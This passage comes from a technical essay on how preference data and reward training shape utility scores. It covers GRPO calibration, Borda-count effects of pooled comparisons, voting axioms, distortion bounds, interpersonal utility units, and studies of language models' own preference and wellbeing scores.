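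Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies building reward functions in theory, but that human feedback fits its assumptions poorly because preferences change over time and with how a screen displays the options. A more basic problem is that the theorem requires preferences between lotteries, and annotators who compare two finished texts don't provide any.

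Even a reward with the right distances between scores can lead to bad gambles if the training method rescales it. For example, a common reward for a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets −0.61 on average and a forecast of 99% gets −1.39, so the honest forecast does better. But suppose that GRPO compares these two forecasts as a group of two. The 99% forecast gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes each large loss count no more than each small gain. Training therefore pushes the model towards 99%.

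Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this overconfidence in practice. They trained a language model to predict whether switching off or altering a gene would have a strong effect on cells. With standard GRPO, the model's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Without the division, the difference was about 4 points. Yes-or-no accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

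*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. In large groups, the division in effect replaces each outcome's true probability *q*ₖ with a number proportional to *q*ₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the spread of the forecasts' scores if outcome *k* happens. Outcomes that would spread the scores widely therefore get too little weight. In the paper's experiments on real events, the division again made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same.

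The same distortion could make an agent reckless. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 with a probability of 90% and −20 otherwise. The risky action loses 1.1 on average. If half the responses in a group choose each action, and all the risky responses in the group have the same outcome, the risky action has an advantage of +1 in a good group and −1 in a bad one. Its average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training makes it more common. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, its average advantage is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55, and training makes it rarer. Large groups with independent outcomes for each response would also avoid the error, because good and bad outcomes would be divided by the same standard deviation.

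## What do the scores mean when many people's rankings are pooled?

Suppose 100 people compare two outcomes, X and Y. Sixty would be 1 unit of welfare better off with X, and the other forty would be 10 units better off with Y. Assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone. The majority prefers X, but Y produces the larger total gain, 400 units to 60.

Suppose 60 of 100 people are better off under outcome X, the other 40 are better off under Y, and everyone chooses the outcome that is better for them. X then wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores X above Y by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if each of the 40 stood to gain a hundredth of a unit from Y or a thousand units. It would also be the same if all 100 people slightly preferred X and each chose it 60% of the time. The model infers the size of the gap from how inconsistent the answers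 are, and pooled answers don't show whether each person wavers or different people firmly disagree.

### Why the pooled score follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks outcomes by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives an outcome's average chance of winning against the others. The result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is.

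The proof is short. Let *p*(*a*, *c*) be the share of people who choose *a* over *c*. Suppose that every pair comes up equally often and that the model can give each outcome any score *û*. Setting the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for each outcome *a*,

Σ σ(*û*(*a*) − *û*(*c*)) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*),

where both sums run over the other outcomes. At the best fit, each outcome's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Now add one half to both sides, as if *a* had also tied with itself. The left side becomes *f*(*û*(*a*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *û*(*c*)) over all the outcomes. This function is the same for every outcome and always increases, so the outcome with more wins must have the higher score.

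We can see the effect in the example by adding a third outcome, Z, which is nearly identical to Y but 0.1 units worse for everyone. The sixty rank the outcomes X, Y, Z, and the forty rank them Y, Z, X.

| Outcome | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 60 |
| Y | 40 | – | 100 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 400 |
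| Z | 40 | 0 | – | 0.20 | 0 | 390 |

Total welfare counts each person's worse option out of X and Y as 0. X scored higher when there were only two outcomes, but Y now does, although nobody has changed their preference between X and Y. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example of the same pattern, with five people choosing between colours.

The distances between the scores are even less reliable than their order. Y and Z are almost equally good for everyone, but their scores are the furthest apart because everyone agrees which is better. An agent choosing between X for certain and a coin toss between Y and Z would compare 1.24 with 0.77 and take X, for a total welfare of 60 instead of an expected 395. The scores imply a break-even probability of 0.80 for X, but no one in the group has such a break-even point, because the sixty would keep X rather than take any gamble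 between Y and Z, and the forty would give up X for any of them.

Near copies like Z are common in reward-model data because a language model often phrases the same answer in many ways. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, although someone must first decide which responses count as close. They also note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which would put X first again.

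Siththaranjan and colleagues give another explanation of how the Borda count differs from average utility. The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an outcome with the outcome's percentile in that person's ranking of all outcomes, then averages the percentiles. If most outcomes are middling, very good and very bad ones count for less than in an average of utilities. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

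Pooling recovers the order of average utilities in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every outcome, and a technical condition holds. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that order from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They add that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could itself be dangerous.

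Their experiment shows the effect of pooling on real data. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the helpfulness model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the pooled model 25%. They also trained models that give each response a distribution of scores. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

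### When pooling breaks basic rules of voting

Pooled scores can be judged by standards other than average utility. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests them against two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

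The scores fitted to the table violate the second axiom. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, so the scores should follow the order X, Y, Z, but the fit puts Y first. The first axiom holds when every response has its own free score, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. It can fail when the model computes scores from features of the responses, as real reward models do.

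Ge and colleagues proved this for linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In a simplified version of their construction, 60% of raters want more of two features, and 40% want less of the first and don't care about the second. They compare three responses with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so every pair splits 60 to 40, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The step from the third response to the second adds one unit of each feature, and the step from the second to the first adds one unit of the first feature only. These steps can raise the score by the same amount only if the second feature has a weight of zero.

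Suppose we add a near copy of each response, and the copy of the third has the features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the first group because the copy's features add up to 0.01 and the second because its first feature is lower. But adding the copies barely changes the best weights, so the model still gives almost no weight to the second feature and a positive weight to the first. It therefore scores the copy below the original, even though every rater prefers the copy.

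Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the model's weights as a limited resource, used mostly to fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. They prove that Pareto optimality can also fail for polynomial models of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of fixed width. For linear models, they show that it holds in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and involve equally large differences. The proofs don't establish how often failures occur. Unanimity is also rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that an AI developer wants to combine.

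Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the model to majority choices instead of individual ones. This satisfies majority consistency, but they proved that every linear rule that uses only majority choices violates Pareto optimality (PO). Their solution, "leximax Copeland subject to PO", chooses among the rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills each place from the top down with the response that wins the most majority contests among those that can still be ranked there. The rule satisfies both axioms, and raising the winning response in someone's ranking never makes that response lose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm for linear models, which violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does.

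The leximax rule corrects only the order of the options. Any weights that produce the chosen ranking satisfy the rule equally well, so its scores contain no information about how far apart the options are. In the first example, it would choose X, as majority consistency requires, and lose 340 units of welfare.

### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

How inconsistently people choose can reveal something about the size of their gains, which their rankings don't show. Suppose each person in the first example follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with score gaps equal to their gains. Each of the sixty then chooses X only 73% of the time, while the forty almost always choose Y. X wins about 44% of all comparisons, so the pooled score correctly favours Y. But if everyone's gains were three times as large, the sixty would choose X 95% of the time, X would win 57% of comparisons, and the pooled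 score would wrongly favour X. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains that one comparison from each of many people reveals the average chance of choosing X, not the average gain from X. The two can favour different outcomes because the logistic curve relating gains to chances is not a straight line.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by "distortion", which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(β[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]), where β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. They consider one prompt at a time and an unlimited number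 of people.

With one comparison per person and many possible outcomes, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (β/2) · (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β)).

If people choose their worst possible outcome over their best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and *D* is about 2.34. The proof uses a population much like the forty and the sixty. Suppose 10.4% of people have a utility of 1 for one special outcome and 0 for everything else. The other people have 0 for the special outcome and 0.05 for everything else. Every pair of outcomes then splits almost exactly 50 to 50. The special outcome has an average utility of 0.104 and each of the others averages about 0.045, but no one can tell from the comparisons which outcome is special.

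A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It doesn't assign scores. Instead it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. The argument rests on an inequality that holds for any two utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1:

σ(β(*u* − *v*)) − ½ ≤ β(*Lu* − *ℓv*), with *L* = ¼ and *ℓ* = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

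Let *u* be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and *v* their utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The left side of the inequality, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The highest average utility is therefore at most *D* = *L*/*ℓ* times the Nash policy's average utility.

The guarantees for standard training are weaker. The table gives the worst-case distortion when β is 4.6:

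| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Reward model and training, or DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the responses the policy can give. Suppose that 96% of people have utilities of 1 for response C, 0.22 for A and 0 for B, while the other 4% have 1 for B and 0 for the others. Suppose also that almost all the comparisons are against C. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the 4% strongly prefer it, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting policy almost never gives C and training must stay close to that policy, the choice is effectively between A and B. Training then favors B, although A's average utility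 is about five times as high. Gölz and colleagues also found that standard training has no finite bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

As β grows, *D* grows without limit, because people who always choose what is better for them reveal nothing about how much better it is. But typical losses can be far smaller than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. Although *D* is infinite in that case, Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups. A version whose policy could vary by group reduced this to 1.08. However, every policy had to stay close to an equal mixture of the four coffees, which limited the possible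 losses, and the equal mixture itself gave 1.12. The choice of coffee is also unlike the Pell Grant, where a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

### Whose unit?

All these results assume that we can add up different people's utilities. But different people's vNM scales have no common unit, as the example of the two travellers and their tickets showed. Here, dividing the forty people's scores by 20 would reduce their total gain under Y from 400 to 20 and make X the better outcome. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which units to use.

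A common solution, sometimes called relative utilitarianism, is to give each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 before adding. This assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. If X and Y are the only outcomes, each person's gain becomes 1 and the sum is just a majority vote. Now add an outcome W that everyone ranks last, 9 units below Y for the sixty and 2.5 units below X for the forty:

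| Scale | Each of the sixty gains from X | Each of the forty gains from Y | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 10 | 60 | 400 |
| 0 to 1, outcomes X and Y | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 to 1, outcomes X, Y and W | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6 | 32 |

An outcome that nobody would choose has reversed the decision. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Kenneth Arrow.

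Supporters answer that equal scales give everyone an equal say. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares this to giving each voter one vote, and points out that otherwise the people with the most magnified utilities would dominate the total. But an equal say is a principle of fairness, and it doesn't imply that people have equal welfare at stake. Equal scales could give the same weight to a student who needs a grant to afford college and one who finds the information mildly tedious.

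The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued for the 0-to-1 rule in 1995 without appealing to fairness. He reasoned that if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, someone at the bottom of their own ranking has no satisfied preferences, so nobody else's bottom can be lower. The same reasoning applies at the top. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the available options, so adding W to the menu would change nothing if people had already thought of it. If someone's scale has no top or bottom, he thought comparison was impossible.

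Hausman did not recommend using the rule to measure welfare. The rule implies that a person who can imagine greater bliss is worse off than someone else in the same circumstances, because the same life is further from the top of their scale. He took such results as evidence against identifying welfare with preference satisfaction. If he is right, the 0-to-1 rule is the correct way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied, but not how well off they are.

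Another approach is to measure everyone's utility against a commodity. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines the common unit as the value to each person of one more unit of a chosen commodity. This makes sums of utility well defined, but the paper does not claim that they reflect how people feel. If the commodity were money, an extra pound would count the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

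A shared β is a yardstick of this kind, with choice noise as the unit. Suppose two people would gain equally from their preferred outcomes, but one chooses carefully and picks the better outcome 99% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 70% of the time. The log odds are 4.6 and 0.85, so a model with a shared β would assign the careful person a gain more than five times as large.

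The Borda count also compares people, even though its only inputs are rankings. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) quotes the economist Eric Maskin's observation that one person who ranks *x* two places above *y* exactly cancels two people who rank *y* one place above *x*. This explains why adding Z reversed the order of X and Y. Before Z was added, the forty ranked Y one place above X, and the sixty outweighed them. With Z in between, the forty rank Y two places above X, so they count as eighty people against the sixty.

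## Do language models' own preference scores predict their choices under risk?

A language model can answer thousands of questions about its preferences, so researchers can fit scores to one model's choices instead of pooling the answers of many people. They can also ask the same model about lotteries and check whether its answers agree with the distances between the scores. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this for 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

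### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You receive a horse". In each question, they presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked the model which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

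With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. By default the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, favouring pairs whose scores looked close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average value and spread.

The averages serve as the model's utilities. For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, they predicted 92.0% of the choices not used in the fit. The same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3%, so GPT-4o's choices have a consistent order. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

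Both results concern only the order of the scores, because a prediction counts as correct if the model usually chooses the higher-scoring outcome. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences between outcomes that are certain define a utility function only up to monotonic transformations.

The fit infers the distances between outcomes from how one-sided the answers are. But GPT-4o gave its more common answer 90.3% of the time on average, so many pairs must have been close to unanimous. A model that would choose an outcome 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of choosing it in all 20 trials, and one that would choose it 99.99% of the time almost always does so. If all outcomes had equal spreads, the distance for the 99.99% preference would be more than twice the distance for the 95% preference, yet 20 trials often can't distinguish them.

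### The lottery test

To test the distances between scores, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the options. They fitted a score to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted mean of its prizes' scores. The model's error is the average absolute difference between the two.

Suppose the fitted scores are 0 for a kayak, 0.5 for a horse, 1 for a furnished apartment, and 0.5 for a coin toss between the kayak and the apartment. The toss's score equals the average of its two prizes' scores, so the error is zero. Squaring the scores gives 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which preserves the order of the options and the accuracy on held-out comparisons. But the two prizes' scores still average 0.5, while the toss now scores 0.25, so the squared scores fail the test. Davidson and Marschak stated this requirement for coin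 tosses, and the test extends it to other lotteries.

More capable models had smaller errors. The correlation between error and score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was −0.874. The researchers also tested "implicit" lotteries, whose probabilities the model must estimate itself. For example, the preference score for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average preference score for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The correlation was weaker for these lotteries, at −0.676. Their errors are also harder to interpret, because they could come from the model's probabilities as well as its preference scores.

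On the chart for ordinary lotteries, the error falls from roughly 1.0 for the weakest models to 0.3 for the strongest, but whether 0.3 is small enough depends on how far apart the prizes are. Suppose a model can only rank a coin toss between its two prizes, and its choices place the toss at a random point between them. If the prizes are 1.2 apart, this model's average error is also 0.3. Gaps of that size are plausible, since the five outcomes that the paper uses to illustrate its scores range from −0.76 to 0.92. Comparing the strongest models with this simple one would show how much of their performance comes from correct distances between outcomes.

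Noise may also explain part of the trend. Weaker models answer less consistently, which makes the scores of both the lotteries and their prizes less accurate. The error would then fall as models became more consistent, even if their attitudes to risk stayed the same.

Language models, like people, can follow expected utility to varying degrees. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) treats expected utility as a standard and proposes a graded measure of how closely an agent's choices follow it. For decisions, the most useful result would be the error in each break-even probability, since the average error over many lotteries can hide large errors for a few important outcomes.

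### What the scores imply about saving lives

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. The researchers asked models about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the scores very well:

*U*(*N* lives) = *a* · ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* differ between countries. They then calculated how many lives in one country the model values as much as a given number in another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

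An exchange rate of this kind needs only the order of the scores, because it depends on which two quantities are equally good. The logarithmic spacing matters only when lives are at risk. On the fitted curve, an even chance of saving 1 person or 10,000 people has the score

½ · (*a* ln 1 + *b*) + ½ · (*a* ln 10,000 + *b*) = *a* ln 100 + *b*,

which is the same as saving 100 people for certain. An agent maximising this score would save 101 people for certain rather than take the coin toss, which saves about 5,000 people on average.

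GPT-4o might choose that way, but the curve could have another explanation. If a model's answers become less consistent as the ratio between two numbers approaches 1, it will choose 1,100 lives over 1,000 about as reliably as 110 over 100. Fitting scores to these equal rates gives equal gaps between the scores, which produces a logarithmic curve. Fechner got his logarithmic curve in much the same way, by counting just-noticeable differences as equal steps. The curve would then describe how easily the model tells large numbers apart. Lotteries over numbers of lives could distinguish the two explanations, but a low average error across mixed lotteries could not.

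### Choices between risky portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) study risk directly by giving twelve models menus of investments. Each investment is described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model answers with a single letter.

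A single-letter answer removes one of the assumptions behind scores fitted to comparisons. Before writing each word or part of a word, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every possible continuation. The usual method of sampling then gives

odds of A over B = exp[(logit of A − logit of B) / *T*],

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that controls randomness. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable unit. The logistic link function, which researchers can only assume for human raters, follows here from how the software picks its answer. For models whose internal calculations are open to inspection, Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly. For closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

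Logits alone don't determine the distances between values, so Buchanan and Foster also assume that each logit is a positive affine function of the option's value, with the same multiplier for every menu. If logits instead rose with value along a curve, they would rank the options correctly but give the wrong distances between them. Using logits therefore replaces an assumption about the link function with one about how logits relate to value.

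They then describe each model's attitude to risk with a single number. For example, suppose an investment's value is its expected return minus *k* times the square of its standard deviation. Option A is worth 0.05 − 0.01*k* and option B is worth 0.12 − 0.04*k*, so a model prefers the safer option A if its *k* is above about 2.3. Varying the returns and risks narrows the range of possible values for *k*.

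All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so an investor would get different portfolios from the same menu depending on which company's model they asked. Expected utility can explain this risk aversion by a utility that rises more slowly at higher returns.

The models did well on several of Buchanan and Foster's six consistency tests. They almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both risk and return, ranked investments transitively, and responded smoothly to small changes in either attribute. They did worst when the presentation changed in ways that should not matter. Moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their intensity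 is not.

They add that this instability becomes visible only near indifference. Suppose moving an option lowers its logit by 0.6, at a temperature of 1. If the option was ahead by 4, the model's chance of choosing it falls from 98% to 97%. If it was ahead by 0.4, the chance falls from 60% to 45% and the preference reverses. Since a break-even probability is a point of indifference, this instability can distort its measurement even when a ranking of the same options is reliable.

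### High scores that don't act as incentives

In the tests so far, a model picks an option. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ask whether the scores also affect how well a model does a task. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

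The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt said the text was an entry in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who saw only the task and the texts, decided which text was better. There were 8,400 such comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

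| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won, excluding ties | Clear improvement, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring outcome or low-scoring outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' preferences had at most a small average effect. The models wrote worse texts when a win would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the consequences of winning. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and that training may produce a different response from an ordinary preference.

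This experiment is also relevant to choices under risk, because a better text raises the chance of the outcome. If extra effort increases the chance of winning by *q*, an agent maximising its expected score should make the effort when

*q* × (score if the sponsor funds the outcome − score otherwise) > cost of the effort.

Outcomes with higher scores should therefore produce better work, unless effort is such a small burden that even a low-scoring outcome justifies the agent's best work. But appeals for effort improved most texts, so the models were not already doing their best.

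A defender of the scores could reply that the models may not have believed a sponsor would really fund anything. The appeal for effort may also have worked by indicating what kind of text the judges wanted, since it made the texts longer and their vocabulary rarer. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a large gap between scores as a strong motive. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The scores may therefore predict what a model recommends better than how hard it works.

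### From preferred outcomes to "experiences"

These studies measure a model's preferences, which may be unrelated to its own welfare. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, uses similar methods to measure what it calls functional wellbeing, and takes no position on whether models are conscious. The "experiences" it compares include images, audio clips, and the conversation transcripts mentioned in the first section. According to Williams, the researchers collected these comparisons from 56 models, and the conversations covered more than 300 categories.

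The average scores run from +2.30 to −1.63, with zero meant to separate good experiences from bad ones. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot locate that zero point. Williams reports that the researchers used a separate technique to find it and also asked models to compare bundles of experiences.

Comparing bundles of experiences can establish both a zero point and the distances between scores, if a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its experiences. An experience is above zero if adding it to a bundle makes the bundle better. On the published scores, a bundle of positive personal reflection and an attempted jailbreak is worth 2.30 − 1.63 = 0.67, so a model should be almost indifferent between this bundle and a coding task, which scores 0.70. If we doubled only the positive scores, the order of single experiences would stay the same, but the bundle would be worth 2.97 and the coding task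 1.40, so the model should prefer the bundle.

Williams says that the bundle comparisons suggest the preferences have cardinal structure. These comparisons are better evidence about the distances between scores than success at predicting single comparisons. They still depend on the experiences not affecting each other's value, like the appliances in Suppes and Winet's proposed experiment. Because the bundles involve no risk, they can show only how strongly a model prefers one experience to another.

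The Center's AI Wellbeing Index is the share of a model's experiences that are not "confidently negative". Calculating it requires the order of the scores and a zero point, but not the distances between scores. The index can still be sensitive to where the zero is placed. Of the 18 categories on the published list, 8 have positive scores. Lowering the zero by 0.4 would raise that number to 13, because five categories score between −0.38 and −0.04. The index does not count slightly or uncertainly negative experiences as negative, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in the zero.

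The researchers also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the scores from comparisons was 0.47, and it was higher for more capable models. At 0.47, a linear fit between the two measures would account for only about 22% of the variation in either. The two methods can thus imply quite different break-even probabilities for the same experience, and the correlation does not show which is closer to the truth.

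### What do the experience scores measure?

Williams accepts that the models' answers are systematic, but argues that they don't show the models have anything that works like pleasure or pain. The scores may instead measure preferences, since a system can be disposed to choose one thing over another without either being pleasant or unpleasant for it. Or they may reflect judgments about value, such as a learned belief that jailbreaking is wrong. A bored participant in an economics experiment can keep track of what different options are worth without feeling better or worse as the values change.

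The model may also be role-playing. Asking which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy or sad, which may prompt it to answer as a character who can be.

To look for effects on behaviour, the researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models used it more often in conversations with lower predicted scores. Williams considers this closer to a test of pleasure and pain than most of the other evidence, but points out that the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. A model might also end a conversation because it judges the request inappropriate, and that same judgment could make it report being less happy. The researchers did not test whether models would prolong or seek out high-scoring conversations.

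They also trained simple linear predictors, called probes, on the internal activity of twelve models. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the activity contains information about the preferences, but not that this information causes the choices. Gilg and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Williams describes, tested causation by changing the activity along a direction similar to the probes'. This altered the choices of one model, Gemma-3-27B, as predicted. The same intervention had no effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged.

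*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues more optimistically that good empirical work on such states is possible, and proposes three tests for when researchers can justifiably attribute one to a model. It also cites evidence from 25 models of an internal "pain direction" that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. If that evidence holds up, it would support the claim that models have such states, but we would still need a separate argument that equal differences in a published score correspond to equal differences in those states.

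### What passing a lottery test would show

Suppose a future model passes the expected-utility test almost perfectly, and its answers don't depend on the order or wording of the options. Its scores would then be vNM utilities for the choices it states. The break-even probabilities calculated from them would be correct, and we could use the scores to predict its stated choices between new lotteries over the same outcomes. This would improve on a score that only predicts which outcome the model prefers. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that we would need to check separately whether the predictions hold when the model carries out a task.

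A model's preference scores could predict its choices under risk without measuring welfare. Many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are events in the world, such as a fall in global poverty. A model's preference for less poverty over a kayak is little evidence of which would be better for the model, and the utilities it assigns to people's lives need not match how good those lives are for the people living them. Even for outcomes that affect only the model, treating its vNM utility as its welfare requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, which is as disputable for a machine as for a person.

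A model could also pass the test because of how its developers trained it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to show levels of risk aversion that they had chosen, and its choices closely matched those levels. Developers could train a model to value every lottery at the average score of its prizes, using whatever scores they liked. The model would pass even if jailbreaks scored higher than kindness.

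Failing the test would not prove that the scores are wrong about welfare either. The scores in *AI Wellbeing* could fail it and still correctly represent how much better one experience is than another, as the relatively risk-averse traveller's strength scale does. An agent could then use them to choose between gambles on a model's behalf only if it had some reason to set aside the model's own aversion to risk.

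## What extra data can reveal the strength of a preference?

Scores fitted to comparisons get their distances from the assumed link function and from how consistently people answer. Developers could also collect data that bear on the distances more directly. Each source needs its own assumption:

| Data | Assumption that turns the data into distances | Scale if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
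| Choices between lotteries | People value lotteries by expected utility at the stated odds | vNM utility |
| Stated strength ("slightly better") | Raters use each phrase for the same range of gaps in every comparison | Strength of preference, in coarse steps |
| Willingness to pay | An extra dollar matters equally however much a person has already paid | Strength of preference, in money |
| Response time | A larger gap makes a choice faster, and nothing else about a pair affects speed | Order of the gaps |
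| Agreement between raters | Raters share the same values and differ only through noise, which is equal for every pair | Order of the gaps, or the gaps themselves if we know the link function |

Only choices between lotteries measure vNM utility directly. The other sources measure strength of preference at best, so using them to evaluate gambles requires a further assumption about attitudes to risk.

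### Why rankings within prompts are not enough

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the language model a developer prefers overall if the only data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The proof uses only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a question about spelling. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers A overall, while another cares more about spelling and prefers B. Both rank the two answers to each question the same way, so their comparisons produce identical data. An algorithm given this data returns the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because the two developers would agree on all of them.

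Trade-offs between prompts occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

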